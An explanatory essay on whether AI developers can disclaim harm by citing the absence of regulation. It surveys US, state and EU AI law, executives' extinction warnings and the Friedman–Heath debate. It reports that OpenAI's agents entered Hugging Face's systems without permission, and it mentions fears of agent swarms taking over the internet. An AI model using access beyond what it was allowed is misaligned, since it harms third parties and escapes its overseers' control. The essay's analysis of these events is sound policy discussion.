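# Whether AI developers can disclaim harm by pointing to the absence of regulation

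## What does it mean to blame missing regulation, and which rules already exist?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often warn that their products carry serious risks, and several have asked governments to regulate the industry. They keep releasing those products in the meantime. When a product does harm, a developer or its defenders may argue that the developer is not to blame because no AI-specific rule forbade what it did (the absence-of-regulation defence). Critics answer that a company gives up its own responsibility when it warns of a danger, keeps releasing the product and leaves the remedy to government (the abdication charge).

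Events at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show how the dispute arises. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without permission. By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen its AI safety law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On September 9, it turned to Congress. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's requests, including testing protocols, independent assessment,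 incident reporting and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release.

A company can call for regulation and still accept that it must answer for what it has already done. The call becomes a defence only when someone cites the lack of a rule as a reason not to hold the company responsible, and "responsible" has more than one meaning.

### Blame, liability and prevention

To blame a company morally is to hold that it acted wrongly in the past, given what it knew and what else it could have done. Legal liability also concerns past conduct, but a court decides it and can order the company to pay, order it to stop, or punish it. A company can also have a duty to prevent future harm without having done anything wrong. For example, OpenAI had reason to contain its agents better in August even if nobody could have predicted what they did in July.

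The aftermath of the breach showed that these are separate. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. LASST did not ask for damages; it is using legal liability for a past act to enforce a duty about future ones. OpenAI denied breaking the law, calling the suit "completely without merit", but acknowledged that the breach was a serious incident.

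Responsibility also has to be assigned to someone, and several parties are usually involved when a model harms a person. For a tool that checks drug prescriptions, one company trains the underlying model and a software firm builds the tool on top of it. Both are developers, a term that covers any company that trains a model or builds one into a product and releases it. The hospital that adopts the tool is the deployer, because it uses someone else's AI system in its own work. The doctor who reads the output is the user.

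Moral blame depends on knowledge and control, so several of these people can share it. When a doctor ignores an obvious error, that does not excuse a developer that knew its model made such errors. Legal liability depends on who sues whom, where, and under which law. General tort law (the law of compensation for injury) mostly determines this, together with any liability shields and pre-emption that legislators add. Anyone who can still prevent harm has a duty to do so. Only the developer can retrain the model or withhold it from release, but the hospital can have a pharmacist check every result, and the doctor can decline to rely on the model's output.

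In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI both trained and ran the agents, so there was no separate deployer or customer to share the responsibility.

### Four forms of the defence

Blaming missing regulation can mean making at least four arguments, and answering one may not answer the others. Companies seldom state any of them in full. In the examples below, a company or executive relies on the central premise, sometimes without any particular harm to excuse.

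The simplest way to blame missing regulation is to argue that no rule forbade what the developer did. OpenAI's reply to LASST comes close to this, since the company concedes that a serious incident occurred but denies breaking California law. A narrower argument would be that no AI-specific rule applied, which doesn't rule out that the developer broke some other law.

The authority form is the view that elected institutions should decide how much risk a society accepts, and that a private company would be overstepping if it decided this alone. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a June 2026 statement in which Lehane said that safety frameworks should continue to come "through democratic institutions".

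In the competition version of the argument, a developer that holds back alone loses the market to less careful rivals without preventing the danger, so only a rule that binds everyone would help. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), told *Time* in February 2026 that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed on.

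A developer who argues notice claims that it gave fair warning, so the public and the government knew of the danger, and those who kept using the product or declined to regulate it share responsibility for the outcome. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Logan Graham of Anthropic told the New York City Council in October that "getting this wrong has real consequences" and that the company welcomed "smart regulation".

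These arguments concern different kinds of responsibility. The permission argument is mainly a defense against legal liability. The authority argument is about who has the duty to prevent harm. The competition argument is about blame, since it claims that the developer had no better option, and the notice argument would shift some of the blame to the people who were warned. The permission argument also depends far more than the others on the facts about what the law already forbids.

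### No AI statute is not the same as no law

People often conflate three claims about missing regulation: that Congress has passed no general safety law for advanced AI, that no AI-specific safety law exists, and that no law applies. In early December 2026, only the first was true. California and the European Union both had AI-specific safety laws in force, and other laws already applied before those two existed.

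LASST's suit, for example, rests on California's existing computer-access law, which applies to breaking into computers whether or not AI is involved. Federal criminal law covers similar conduct, and a presidential order of June 2026 directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to enter computers illegally. At a Senate hearing the day after LASST sued, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, asked why developers should not simply be held to the ordinary principle of American law that "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing laws may already offer some ways to hold them to it, Liu reported. How well those ways work against AI developers is a harder question.

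### Federal policy in the United States

The June order, the main federal instrument, is voluntary. President Trump signed it on June 2, less than two weeks after calling off a signing ceremony for an earlier version. It set up a process through which developers of "covered frontier models", the most advanced systems, may give the government access for up to 30 days before release so that officials can look for national security risks. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The order gave the director of the National Security Agency 60 days to decide, in consultation with other officials, which models count.

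The order does not require developers to do anything. EY noted that it creates no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, and that a compulsory system would probably need an act of Congress. The White House wrote that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The review is also not aimed at the more everyday harms a chatbot might do to its user. Some developers had already agreed in May to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, early access to their models. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes further voluntary promises that six companies made in the White House Accord in September.

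Congress has produced many proposals but has not enacted a statute. In June, two House members, one from each party, released a discussion draft of more than 250 pages called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers of frontier models to undergo outside audits, publish transparency reports, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. In exchange, it would have displaced state laws on model development for three years, though states could still have regulated how people use models.

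Two narrower, easily confused bills concern a "kill switch". One, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced in the House on July 23 by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

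John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, sponsored the Senate's version, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would also require a switch but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The worry is partly that a loosely drafted duty meant for the developer of a powerful model might reach everyone who builds on it. A shutdown duty also helps only once somebody has noticed that a running system is misbehaving.

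A broader Senate effort made less progress. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers of the most capable models a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 14, when no text was public, that the draft would also override state AI laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

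New proposals arrived in the first days of December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would set up a licensing system. Advanced models would need approval before release, and independent organisations would do the testing.
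- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent testers, but it contains no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make models meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain in capability.

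None of the three bills would displace stronger state laws, a sharp change from the June and September drafts. Only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues otherwise favour the bill but regard this delay as its biggest problem.

### California and New York

With Congress deadlocked, states have written the binding American rules. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and must publish and follow a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about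 critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must register with a new state office and publish a safety framework. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much tighter deadline than California's. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Fines run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). On November 17, the state attorney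 general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. A similar statute, SB 315, takes effect in Illinois in 2027.

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that requiring openness in this way is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that the state approves nothing in advance, and a developer largely writes the safety standard it must meet.

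The definition of harm matters just as much. The New York law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of several listed ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon. Some smaller harms count as critical safety incidents, for example when a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt. A prescription tool that recommends a fatal dose to one patient, or a chatbot that gives one user dangerous advice, would ordinarily fall outside both categories. Hospitals, doctors and other deployers and users have no duties under either state's law.

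### The European Union

The EU AI Act also covers smaller models. Since August 2025, its duties on "general-purpose" models have applied to any provider that puts one on the EU market, including American companies. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The provider must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on its model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data.

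Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities.

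Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but a provider does not need its approval to release one. The Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so they have to seek it under other laws.

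## Have developers who warn about their own products abdicated responsibility?

Current laws do not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so each company decides for itself, even when its own leaders say the technology could kill enormous numbers of people. Critics accuse companies in this position of abdicating responsibility.

### The warnings from 2023 to mid-2026

AI executives first prominently issued such warnings in 2023, while they were releasing new products. In May, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. Two weeks after the hearing, he signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). More than 350 researchers, executives and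 others signed it, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei testified to the Senate in July, two weeks after Anthropic released Claude 2. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* later pointed out that nobody had forced these people to liken their own product to nuclear war, and that they now seemed baffled when the public believed them.

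Some observers doubted the motive from the start. Maria Eitel, once Nike's head of corporate responsibility, wrote in *Corporate Responsibility in the Age of AI* (Project Syndicate, August 2023) that calls for regulation from the people behind the technology came across "largely as public-relations campaigns and corporate stall tactics". A company stalls by asking for rules it expects to arrive late or never, and selling what it likes in the meantime. That explanation fits the executives better than it fits some other signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had just left Google and had no product to sell.

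By July 2026 the requests had become more specific. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test the most advanced models before release. The industry had previously relied on companies' own reports. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed objections to this request, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could, in theory, stop itself.

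### September 2026

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

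Coxon then discussed why these developers keep building AI. He said that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed how much is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and so they must get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take by itself. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

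The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A Fortune article (2026) criticized Coxon for giving no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign, and for proposing no legislation. The criticism is fair but limited, because many of Coxon's claims were about what people inside the companies believe, and a senior colleague confirmed those claims within a day.

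The colleague was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here" and, giving his own estimate rather than the company's, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quoted him as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he believed that Anthropic was trying its best.

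Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). From this, the post reasonably infers that the chief executive and the man who quit in protest disagree about what the facts require a company to do, rather than about the facts themselves.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. He said AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. He also cited the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident as a sign of what more capable agents with similar faults might do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

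In 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, so the companies could not have used the extra time well. He thinks current models are different, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

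Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading developer would admit outside evaluators to work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, without waiting for rivals or a law. Amodei stressed that limiting the pace did not mean halting training.

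Within nine hours, the heads of three rival developers had endorsed him (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In an interview released that day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That weekend he urged companies to start coordinating without waiting for legislation (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). He wrote that development need not stop, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be".

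President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. If they did not, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour. Sacks opposes a slowdown and most of the companies' critics want more regulation, but they agree that a company that believes its own warnings can act immediately.

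### How the critics differ

The critics of the September warnings do not trust the companies to set the terms of their own oversight, but they disagree about whether the warnings are sincere and which harms matter most.

In *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026), Salon senior writer Alex Galbraith saw plenty of reasons to doubt Silicon Valley's predictions of doom and asked whether the companies should be responsible for handling the risks they warn about. In an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said that the companies seemed to be courting public favour and trying to set their own safety rules, with midterm elections close and stock market listings ahead.

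Companies can profit from a warning and still believe it. Coxon had left the industry and had nothing to gain from talking up its products, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacks a plan seems unlikely to help sell its shares. Their statements suggest that the fear is real among at least some of the people responsible for the work.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also argues that each part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of everyone.

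Karpf's most concrete objection concerned the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earned as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money would come from funders with a stake in the company. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He expected the relationship to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed. The details of the evaluators' contracts could prove him wrong, but promising them access does not by itself address his concern.

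The digital rights group Fight for the Future distrusts the executives more than Karpf does and takes the danger just as seriously. In the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), director Evan Greer demanded strict regulation that would hold companies accountable for past harm and prevent future harm. She wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to avoid rules that entrench the largest companies.

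Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, is less interested in motives. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) focused on making sure that AI companies decide with the public interest in mind. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) made a similar objection to the White House Accord, arguing that it left developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This criticism applies even if every executive is honest.

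Jason Millar, who works on the ethics of engineering at the University of Ottawa, thinks the warnings are about the wrong thing. In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Millar (2026) noted that executives warn of a future in which AI escapes control, while their own incident reports show that they do not fully control it now. He called existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) a "sleight of hand" because it always concerns a disaster that has not happened yet, and so draws funding and regulatory attention away from harms that have. His examples included disinformation, chatbots that help persuade people to kill themselves, and software that encourages emotional dependence. Researchers had predicted many of these harms and proposed remedies. He added that large failures usually grow out of small ones, so fixing today's problems would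 also be the best protection against a catastrophe.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a related complaint to the Associated Press. She said that talk of extinction draws attention away from the AI systems militaries already use to kill people.

Millar does not show that fear of extinction caused the neglect. Legislators might have ignored chatbot harms anyway, and Amodei did base part of his case on a recent incident. But the American state laws give Millar some support, because they focus on catastrophes and leave out most of the harms on his list.

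Some of these criticisms conflict. A company that issues a warning only as marketing may be guilty of misleading people, but it has not knowingly ignored a danger it believes in. If the company does believe the warning, the complaint about marketing is much weaker and the complaint about conduct much stronger. The charge of abdication therefore applies only if the company believes its warnings, or at least has good evidence that they are true.

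### The charge as an argument

Laid out in full, the charge has five premises:

1. The developer controls how it designs its model and whether it releases it.
2. It knows that its work carries a serious risk.
3. Someone who controls a danger and knows about it has a duty to act on it.
4. Asking the government to act does not discharge that duty.
5. The developer has not taken steps in proportion to the risk it describes.

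If all five are true, the developer has given up a responsibility that is its own.

Control over design and release is the easiest to establish. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download loses control over its later use, but it still chose to publish. Millar observes that developers cannot fully control how their models behave, but they do choose whether to run or sell them.

How much developers know is harder to judge, because it varies with the risk. Nobody has a reliable measure of the chance of extinction. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was when the New York City Council held a hearing on October 5. But a developer doesn't need a precise figure to have a reason for caution. Someone who thinks a bridge may well collapse should not drive a bus across it while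 engineers argue over the odds. Developers also know a good deal about some dangers. They have documented cases of their own agents entering other organisations' systems and of criminals using their models for cyberattacks.

Few people would deny that control and knowledge create some duty, but it is much less clear what that duty requires. A company might have to stop, or only to take reasonable care, and the benefits of the technology also matter. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long delay would also lead to deaths. Other parties share the duty. VandeHei (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, blamed the White House, Congress and the companies together for letting AI grow with "no serious effort to control it". But Congress's failure does not remove a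 developer's share of the duty, because the absence of a law does not make a product safe.

Asking government to regulate does not reduce the danger until somebody acts on the request, and even a law that passes may take many months to come into effect. Altman and Amodei have both conceded that companies can do some things without a law. Companies cannot do other things alone, or cannot do them safely. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between competitors are "legally challenging" and will need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements to limit output. Asking is the right thing to do for those measures, and a company that asks in earnest has done most of its part.

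It therefore matters whether a company that calls for regulation means it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safety regulation, according to Fortune. The group opposed others that OpenAI's investors were funding. A call for regulation can therefore be stronger evidence of good faith from one company than from another.

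Whether the charge holds depends on whether a developer's precautions are proportionate to the risk it describes, and the answer differs across the industry. Taken literally, Hubinger's estimate implies an expected toll of more than 800 million deaths. A team of evaluators seems trivial next to that number, which suggests that anyone who believes the estimate should stop building AI. Amodei disagrees because he thinks developers can make the risk very small by choosing well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

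That is an important commitment, but Anthropic would need to explain what evidence would change its mind. Its head of alignment science says the company has no plan for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that Anthropic has also removed an earlier pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. The company may have had good reasons, but unless it says when it would stop development, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is managing the risk or has merely got used to it.

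Other developers have mixed records. OpenAI put off its stock market listing and told the Associated Press in September that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, but Bores was criticising its record on audits at the time. In July, the Future of Life Institute reported in the summary of its safety index that Meta had improved and xAI had got worse, which makes Musk's endorsement of Amodei two months later less reassuring. The reviewers also found that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier commitments, and that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" across the industry. Developers may dispute the institute's standards because it campaigns for tighter control of AI, but readers can accept its comparisons between companies without accepting every grade.

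Whether a developer has abdicated responsibility depends at least as much on the kind of risk as on the company. If rivals would release their systems anyway, one developer's restraint may remove only part of the extinction risk. That excuse is much weaker for harms that come from a company's own product. OpenAI can contain its own agents and change how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal user whatever its competitors do. The charge of abdication is therefore easier to prove for the present-day harms that Millar and Shoker think the warnings obscure than for extinction risk.

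### The developers' replies

Developers can answer that warning people is part of acting responsibly. They learn about the dangers of advanced models before anyone else, and voters and legislators can't respond to dangers they haven't heard about. Anthropic published its own models' break-ins and its findings about criminal misuse, knowing that critics would use them. A company that only wanted to sell software could have said that everything was fine. Amodei complained in his September essay that the company had been accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for years because it informed the public about risks and argued for regulation.

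This reply is right about the value of warning, but it doesn't answer the premise about proportion, since a doctor who correctly diagnoses a disease still has to treat it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, seemed to accept this when she told the Associated Press that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

Developers also argue that private companies should not settle public questions alone. Nobody elected Amodei or Altman to weigh the risks of AI against cures and economic growth, and Amodei has said he is "deeply uncomfortable" with companies making such decisions. If a few executives decided to withhold a technology that might save millions of lives, many people would call that an abuse of power.

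Coxon and Wheeler agree with much of this but draw the opposite conclusion. Releasing a powerful model also settles a public question, at least for the time being. If a company lacks the authority to withhold the technology from everyone, it is not obvious that it has the authority to expose everyone to the danger. A developer can reply that people in a free society may build anything the law doesn't forbid. That rule is reasonable for most products, whose risks fall mainly on their buyers, but it is much less convincing for a technology that its makers say could kill people who never used it.

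Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the argument most relevant to whether a careful company should keep building. A developer that takes safety seriously and succeeds commercially can raise standards at its competitors. It publishes safety techniques for them to adopt, shares risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry, and attracts talented people. Amodei wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he wrote, those companies almost without fail become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure. As a result, the total risk may be lower than if the careful company had never existed.

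Amodei distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, which is roughly how Coxon described the mood inside Anthropic. He also admits to a "real tension", because a company has more influence if it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up everyone else. He wrote that Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he believes its record supports the strategy.

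There is some evidence that a careful developer can raise standards across the industry. Rival chief executives endorsed the September plan within hours, and the White House Accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised. But endorsements are easy to give, and nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also reported a retreat from earlier commitments, which suggests that competition can lower standards too. Even if the argument is sound, it only helps a company that is more careful than its rivals.

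The last reply is that companies will stop admitting danger if the public punishes them for it, especially if lawyers for injured people can quote the admissions in court. Coxon reported that executives already tone down their public statements. An executive who watched the reaction to Hubinger's frank answer might well tell staff to say nothing next time. Mistral, a French developer, had the worst safety score in the July index, and its leaders were not among those who issued the September warnings. A public that blames only the companies that speak up would scrutinize Anthropic more and let Mistral off lightly.

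In principle, blaming companies for what they knew and did, and giving no credit for silence, would remove the incentive to keep quiet about risks. A silent developer that saw the same test results as a candid one is at least as much at fault. In practice, outsiders often cannot find out what the silent developer saw, so the incentive remains. That is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory, as California and New York do for serious incidents, and to protect employees who speak up, but a weak reason to excuse a company that described a danger accurately and then did little about it.

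### What would show abdication, and what would rebut it

The clearest evidence of abdication would be a company warning of a serious danger but being unable to point to any design decision, test or release date that it changed as a result. Such a company has treated the warning as a substitute for precautions. It would be nearly as damaging if the company lobbied against rules that it publicly requests, or responded to a complaint about a particular injury by calling for legislation when it could have prevented that injury by changing its own product.

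To rebut the charge, a developer needs to show that it made real sacrifices before any law required them. OpenAI's pause in training could be strong evidence, depending on how long it lasted and what the company did in the meantime. The postponed share sale is more ambiguous, because the Associated Press described the stock market as jittery, and a company might delay a listing for that reason alone. Embedded evaluators would be much stronger evidence if they could publish their findings without the company's permission and the company could not dismiss them at will. Those protections would also answer much of Karpf's objection.

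A developer that fears AI could cause human extinction could also publish its estimate of the risk and what evidence would make it stop, so that outsiders could check whether its decisions match its stated beliefs. For more ordinary dangers, the company should be able to show that it looked for harms, fixed those it found, and held the product back when it could not fix them.

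## Does breaking no law mean doing no wrong?

A developer accused of causing one of the everyday harms on Millar's list can often truthfully say that no AI-specific rule forbade what it did. Whether that means it did nothing wrong is part of an older dispute about business in general.

An invented case will help to compare the answers. A company sells a companion chatbot, a program that plays a friend or romantic partner. Its terms of use require users to be at least 18, but the company doesn't check, and it can tell from messages about homework and parents that many users are younger. Its own tests have shown that in long conversations, the chatbot sometimes encourages unhappy users to hide their troubles from their families. No statute where the company operates requires age checks. A 15-year-old who talks to the chatbot for hours a day stops confiding in anyone else and comes to serious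 harm.

The company replies that it broke no law (the permission argument) and that elected legislators should decide whether young people may use such products (the authority argument). Families have sued over real chatbots, but the question here is whether the company did wrong, whatever a court would decide.

### The case for following the law and nothing more

The best-known essay in support of both arguments is *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), by the economist Milton Friedman. He argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and must run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible. For example, he said that an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires, and more than benefits the company, is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or employees. He compared this to a tax, because the executive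 decides whom to tax and how to spend the proceeds, although no voter chose the executive for that job.

He also considered the reply that some problems are too urgent to leave to slow legislatures. He answered that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and are trying to get their way by "undemocratic procedures". The chatbot company could likewise argue that a private firm should not impose age checks on everybody when legislators have not required them, since the checks cost money, drive away customers, and may force adults to hand over identity documents.

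But Friedman also wrote that executives must follow the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", and that companies must compete "without deception or fraud". Both conditions are a problem for the chatbot company. Ethical custom expects adults who deal with children to take more care than any statute spells out. A youth club that found a volunteer urging unhappy teenagers to keep secrets from their parents would act without waiting for a new law. And if the company says its product is for adults while relying on teenagers for its growth, it is deceiving the public.

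A defender could answer that no settled custom exists yet for software that imitates friendship. That answer is weak when a new product poses an old danger, but stronger for questions with no close precedent, such as how much testing a developer should do before letting a model help build its successor.

Friedman objected only to spending that goes beyond the company's own interests. A company that expects lawsuits, or fears losing parents' trust, can pay for age checks for purely commercial reasons. He also accepted that executives have responsibilities as private individuals, which may lead them to refuse to work for particular corporations. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is consistent with Friedman's essay.

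Friedman's doctrine gives developers the most cover when the harm falls on outsiders, as it does with pollution and many of the most serious risks of AI. If a company deceives nobody and no custom applies, he would let it leave the danger to legislators, even if they are slow.

### Duties that do not wait for a rule

The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), accepts more of Friedman's outlook than most critics do. He thinks managers may compete hard for profit and owe a special duty of loyalty only to the owners. He disagrees with Friedman about what else managers owe, and his argument starts from the reason for allowing companies to seek profit.

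In a well-functioning market, competition pushes companies to make what people want at the lowest cost. Economists have proved a version of this claim. Under perfect competition, the market reaches a "Pareto-optimal" state, in which nobody could become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. But the proof holds only if companies cannot push their costs onto outsiders and buyers know what they are buying. When one of these conditions fails, which economists call a market failure, a company can make money without providing the benefit that justifies the pursuit of profit. Heath concludes that companies must not exploit market failures.

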